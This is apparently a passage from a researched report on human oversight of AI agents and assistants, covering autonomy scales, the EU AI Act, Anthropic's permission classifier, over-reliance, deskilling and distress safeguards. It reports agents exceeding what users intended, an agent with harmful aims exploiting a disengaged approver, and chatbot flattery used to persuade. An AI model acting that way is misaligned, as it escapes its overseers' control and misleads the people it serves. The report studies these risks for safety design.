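| L1 | Operator | Directs the work; the agent helps on request | 1 |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over | 2, though a driver supervises everything |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks | None |
| L4 | Approver | Answers only when the agent is stuck or the action is consequential | 3 |
| L5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off | 4 or 5 |

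The two scales differ most at their highest levels, where SAE's levels partly describe what the car can do. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. They classify an agent as L5 if it doesn't involve its user, whether or not it can work without help.

One product can also span several levels. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* rated that agent L2 to L4 because the user could take over at any time but the agent sometimes carried on when the user didn't reply.

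Neither scale sets an enforceable condition on the user. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates that set the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would depend on the agent's model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would have to renew it if any of these changed, but not if an expert handed the agent to a beginner.

The software's conditions also leave out the operator's workload. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually keeps three or four agent sessions going at once and checks in when needed. He goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams, which is sensible, but the software doesn't require it.

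Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open question for L4 and ask how to stop an agent with harmful aims from exploiting a disengaged user. They also propose measuring autonomy by giving the agent a standby user and recording how much help the agent needs to succeed. The same test would show how reliably users reject harmful requests if the standby user had the skill and workload of a typical customer and the agent sometimes asked for approval of something harmful.

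### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act sets conditions on the people who oversee AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a machine too much. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need.

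The Act therefore makes competence a legal requirement and mentions over-trust, but neither article mentions fatigue or limits workload. An overseer with 400 decisions to check in a morning could still reasonably argue that the employer had not provided the necessary support. The Act is more specific about remote identification from biometric data such as faces, where two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

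These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Most coding agents fall outside both groups, so the Act would probably not cover the developer with the old database. Even where the Act applies, an employer can meet a training requirement months before a night when an overseer is too tired to use that training.

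### Should safety depend on the user at all?

There is a good case for designing agents that stay safe when their supervisors are inattentive. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed. Using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. On those figures, a designer with a month to spend should improve the classifier rather than account for the user's tiredness.

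Some protections don't depend on a classifier or on the user. An agent without permission to delete live databases can't delete one, even if a tired developer approves the deletion. A sandbox, a closed environment cut off from the user's other files and systems, limits the damage from any mistake. According to Anthropic, the drawbacks are that someone has to configure each new capability and that tasks needing network access break the isolation. The case for protections that don't depend on the operator is the same as the case for automatic safe stopping in remotely driven vehicles, and it is stronger for agents because stopping one is usually harmless.

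But the reviewer also has to judge what the user wanted. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user intended, the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Agents can also exceed a task without breaking any permission rule, as participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported.

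People seem to be better at answering questions about what they want than at reviewing permission requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to live systems.

A classifier could also make the user's job easier by choosing which actions the user reviews. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous, and the classifier catches 89% of those and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest. These two rates come from different Anthropic tests. The classifier would flag 89 dangerous actions and about 400 safe ones, so the user would review about 489 requests instead of 100,000. About one in five or six would deserve a refusal, instead of one in a thousand, so reading them would no longer feel pointless. With so few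 requests, the agent could also hold the irreversible ones until the user had slept.

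## Should an assistant adapt to its user's skill, reliance or distress?

An agent can delay a risky action until its user has slept, but an assistant that only gives advice leaves the action to the user, who might change a patient's treatment or sign a lease. The assistant can adapt only the conversation, by explaining more, slowing down, asking a question first or declining to answer. To do this selectively, it needs an estimate of each user's state.

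### What an assistant can observe

A chatbot usually has no camera, so it must infer a user's state from signals that are easy to misread: the user's words, the time of each message, any edits to a shared document, earlier conversations if the account stores them, and anything the user says about themselves.

| Signal | What it might mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages at 3 a.m. | The user is tired | A night shift |
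| More spelling mistakes than usual | The user is tired or upset | Typing on a phone on a train |
| Copying a long answer within seconds | Over-reliance | The user plans to check it later |
| "I'm a nurse" | Medical knowledge | A false claim, or a nurse from another specialty |
| A question about fatal doses | Suicidal thoughts | A crime novel, or a worried parent |

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports a laboratory study that looked for better signals of overreliance. The researchers planted plausible false information in a chatbot's answers and measured how much of it ended up in people's finished work. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which summarises the results, 77 people took part, and their tasks were a quiz, an article summary and a trip plan. Those who relied on the chatbot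 too much often copied whole paragraphs and started without reading the task properly.

The researchers could log a split screen, with the task on one side and the chatbot and a search engine on the other. An ordinary chatbot records only its own window, so it can't detect whether a user has checked the original article.

Skill is hard to infer from finished work, because two people can hand in the same AI-assisted program when only one understands it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied competitive programmers' practice records and identified a pattern that suggests AI help, with more first attempts accepted and fewer quick rounds of debugging. Among newer competitors who reached a major contest, those who shifted further towards this pattern tended to do better without AI. The qualifying rounds probably removed people who had let AI replace their practice, so this doesn't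 show that AI made the others better. But signs of heavy AI use are a poor measure of weak skill.

### How readily people accept wrong advice

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people notice that a chatbot is unreliable. In the first, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. The fifth discussion tested how far the student now went along with the chatbot.

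When people learned the correct answer after each discussion, they followed a chatbot that had always been right 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48% of the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive without feedback.

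People also trusted the chatbot at first and became warier only after seeing evidence of mistakes. In the fourth experiment, they followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

The questions were deliberately hard. In a preliminary test, people got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing, so they had little knowledge to help them spot the chatbot's mistakes. They would probably resist the chatbot more on subjects they knew. But people often ask an assistant about things they don't know, and they may discover its mistakes late or never. A driver finds out within seconds that the car hasn't braked, whereas someone who takes bad pension advice may not find out for 20 years.

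Wrong advice from an AI model can mislead experts too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares physicians' answers to medical cases without and with an AI model. When physicians had been right and the model was wrong, they resisted its advice about 65% of the time. Their resistance depended heavily on whether they thought a source cited by the model supported its answer.

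| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted the model's correct answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and resisted the model's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

Suppose the sources caused these differences, and let q be the share of such disagreements in which the model is right. A supporting source then adds 43 percentage points of correct decisions when the model is right and removes 57 when it is wrong, so it helps overall only if

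0.43 × q > 0.57 × (1 − q), or q > 0.57

An assistant that is nearly always right should therefore cite its sources, even though the citations will make its rare mistakes more convincing. But the sources may not have caused the whole difference, because the physicians themselves rated the sources, and someone already inclined to accept an answer may be more generous about whether a source supports it.

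### Remedies, and what they cost

A general disclaimer seems to do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a randomised trial titled "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail". Warnings about a particular answer are more promising. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that people rely less on an answer when it expresses uncertainty in the first person, such as "I'm not sure". This helps only if the hedged answers are mainly the wrong ones. Hedging every answer would also lead people to reject good answers, and *The Decision to Verify* (2026) warns that this can do as much harm as accepting bad ones.

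The same review found that explanations can make people more likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong, while sources can help them reject wrong answers. The physicians' results suggest that sources expose a mistake when they contradict the answer but reassure readers when they seem to support it. Explanations and sources can also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

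Another approach is to make people think before they accept a recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested design features that do this, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. These features reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people tended to like and trust a system less when it helped them perform better. A company that chose features by customer satisfaction might therefore drop the ones that reduce over-reliance. The features also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others.

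An assistant could slow users down only when they trust it too much. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had people work through 30 problems with AI advice. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients. For each problem, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, gave a final answer and then learned the correct one. They also rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

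Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI respond to the user's last trust rating by adding reasons for its answer if the rating was below 5 and reasons the answer might be wrong if it was above 8. In the final experiment, 60 members of the public used a real language model, half with these adjustments and half without. The figures cover questions on which the user and the model at first disagreed.

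| Trust before the question | Measure | Ordinary model | Adaptive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | Wrong answers accepted | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Below 5 | Right answers rejected | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Either | Final answers correct | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Making people with high trust wait 10 seconds before they decided also reduced over-reliance. Someone who asks 60 questions a day and triggers the pause on a third of them would lose only a little over three minutes. Falsely telling people with low trust that the AI was thinking did not help. Adding reasons to every answer worked less well than adding them selectively, and it made the doctors less accurate.

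It is difficult for an assistant to know how much a user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the interaction, and the best had a correlation of only 0.51 with users' own ratings. None scored above 0.5 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases caught. A detector that missed half the moments of high trust, and was wrong in half its alarms, would score 0.5. An assistant could ask users to rate their trust instead, but they would soon discover that a rating of 9 triggers a delay and could avoid it by answering 8.

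High trust isn't always a mistake. The simulated AI in the main experiments was right 71% of the time, about as often as the public (67%) and the doctors (74%) were on their own. In those conditions, a little more doubt improves decisions. But if an assistant is right 98% of the time and its user 70%, arguments against its answers will mostly cast doubt on correct ones. The trigger for such arguments should be a gap between trust and reliability, as Lee and See's account of calibration implies. The assistant therefore also needs a good estimate of its own chance of being wrong.

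### Does AI help weaken skill?

Over time, an assistant may also change what its users can do without it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 software developers learned Trio, a Python library new to them. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, and half could consult a chatbot that would write all the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used.

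According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, participants with the chatbot scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The gap was widest on debugging, the skill people most need when they check an AI's code. The chatbot group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The time saving was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions.

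Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the chatbot. The four who handed over all the coding finished fastest and scored 39%. Seven asked only about concepts and scored 65%, close to the group without AI. Two had the chatbot write the code, then asked it how the code worked, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and nobody assigned people to them, so the developers who asked good questions may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

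The developers also took the quiz right after the task, so it can't show what they would have remembered a month later or whether they would have caught up by using the library at work. It measured how well they learned a new skill, not whether people lose skills they already have.

Evidence on losing a skill comes mostly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths, such as adenomas, that could become cancer. Some clinics use software that marks suspicious spots on the video. A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors carried out without the software. In the three months before their clinics introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, when they used the software only on some days, the figure was 22.4% for patients they examined without it.

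Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, lists reasons to be cautious about the fall in detection. The study did not randomise patients between the two periods, the patient groups differed, and it did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The fall is harder to dismiss, though, because the later group included more men, who were more likely to have adenomas, and this should have raised detection. However, the average number of adenomas per procedure did not fall by a statistically significant amount. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the change could be seasonal, and its search found no other direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill.

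A larger Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI software. The figures show how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before | With the software | After |
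|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors performed no better or worse afterwards than at the start. The software had helped them while it was on, but the benefit did not last. However, three of these seven doctors carried out 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Among the experienced doctors, the margin of error still allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest, and together they do not settle whether the effect is real.

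An assistant could respond by making users do more of the work themselves. ChatGPT has a study mode that offers hints and questions instead of answers, and Claude Code has learning modes. These modes are better as an optional setting than as a default for anyone the software classifies as a beginner, because developers know whether they want to learn the Python library Trio or fix a website quickly. Employers who need someone to catch the AI's mistakes could periodically test that ability without AI, much as remote operators practice taking control.

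### Users in distress

Companies already change what an assistant does when a user seems to be in serious distress. In September 2025, OpenAI said it was beginning to route conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The following month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how common such conversations were:

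- 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent
- 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT
- 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania

Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that these shares of more than 800 million weekly users come to about 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

OpenAI reported that after an update, the share of replies that fell short of its own standards dropped by 65% to 80%. In a separate comparison, clinicians judged that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than the older GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about what counted as a good reply. These are useful measurements of the model's behaviour, but they don't show whether users were safer. To find that out, researchers would have to follow people after the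 conversation, which raises serious privacy problems.

Long sessions are a separate risk, and an earlier OpenAI post listed them as a situation where its safeguards could fall short. By October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its models answered reliably more than 95% of the time in a set of difficult long conversations. It had also added reminders to take a break, but OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on whether people took breaks or felt better for them. The case of the Tesla drivers who learned the timing of their car's warnings suggests that some users will dismiss the reminders out of habit.

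### Teenagers and the new laws

Since August 2026, ChatGPT has had a separate mode for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* says the system will automatically place people in this mode if they give an age in that range or it estimates that they are under 18. The estimate uses signals such as account age, when someone is active and the topics they raise.

In an outside test for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen mode over many days, even after the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. This may be because the testers behaved like adults in other ways, or because the software needs more history. Still, a real 13-year-old who had lied about their age at registration would have been without the extra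 protection during those days.

Parents who link their account to a teenager's are supposed to get an alert in some high-risk situations. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts and received no alerts. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Waiting for a history to build up should reduce false alarms, but it means parents get no alert when a teenager mentions suicide on the first evening. ChatGPT also failed to refer users to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it necessary. That is much worse than the 91% compliance OpenAI reported on its own suicide and self-harm test a year earlier, though the two tests used different prompts and different definitions of a good answer.

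American states have started to require chatbot providers to respond to signs of distress in users. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares laws on chatbots that hold continuing conversations with people. All 12 require the provider to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to help, usually as a condition of offering the chatbot in the state. Colorado and Georgia also require providers to make reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages. Nine of the laws take effect only in 2027, so it is too early to know whether they work.

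California already required chatbots to remind minors periodically to take a break, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a newer bill, *SB 1119* (2026). The governor signed that bill in September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that it limits how long minors may talk to a chatbot and requires the operator to alert parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Like the limit on a lorry driver's hours, the time limit needs no estimate of how the person feels. It does depend on knowing the user's age.

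New York chose to restrict the chatbot's behaviour instead. From January 2027, a companion chatbot may not flatter a child or suggest that it has emotions, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The ban on flattery has some experimental support: Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. An analyst quoted in the article said several of the banned categories were broadly worded or undefined, which could make it hard to distinguish ordinary friendliness from banned behaviour.

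### When adapting does harm

Refusing to talk to a distressed person may leave them with nobody to talk to, especially at night. If an assistant turns away a tired person, they still have to make their decision, but with less information. An assistant can refuse a dangerous request, such as one for self-harm instructions, and continue the conversation. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do something like this, giving a partial or general answer where full detail would be unsafe.

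Many of the people a detector flags will not be at risk. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users with explicit signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (both rates are invented). Among a million weekly users, 0.15%, or 1,500, would have such signs, and the detector would flag 1,350 of them along with 9,985 others. Only about one flagged user in eight would be at risk. Showing all eight a crisis line could be worthwhile for the one who needs it, since it is only a small nuisance to the other seven. Ending all eight conversations or alerting eight families would be much harder to defend.

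Another objection is that adults may take their own risks. This objection is stronger for assistants than for cars, where a drowsy driver endangers strangers. Someone who wants blunt investment advice at midnight, with no pauses or counter-arguments, is mostly risking their own money. But a patient hasn't agreed to their doctor's over-reliance on AI, so a hospital has good grounds to require a pause before its staff accept an AI diagnosis. For adults at home, a company could turn on pauses and counter-arguments by default and let people turn them off. The objection is weakest for children and for people who may be about to end their lives.

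Adapting to a user's state secretly is worse than doing so openly. An assistant that can tell when a user trusts it completely could use that knowledge to choose when to raise doubts or sell something. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust. Disclosure would also let people correct a mistaken estimate. For example, a user wrongly judged to be distressed could explain that they are writing a novel.

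| Response | If the estimate is wrong | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The user loses help they needed | Specific dangerous details, whatever the user's state |
| Slow down | The user loses a few seconds | Quick acceptance of advice that affects other people |
| Explain more | The user has more to read, and may trust a wrong answer more | A user who doubts a well-supported answer |
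| Ask for confirmation | The user answers an extra question | Advice that depends on a fact the user may have got wrong |

A parent who asks at 3 a.m., with several spelling mistakes, how much fever medicine to give a toddler is probably exhausted. A refusal leaves them to work from the label alone, and a long explanation gives them more to misread. The assistant would be more useful if it asked for the child's weight and the strength printed on the bottle, worked out the dose from those, and had the parent check both numbers before measuring it. It should ask a rested parent the same questions at noon, so it doesn't need to determine whether a parent is tired.
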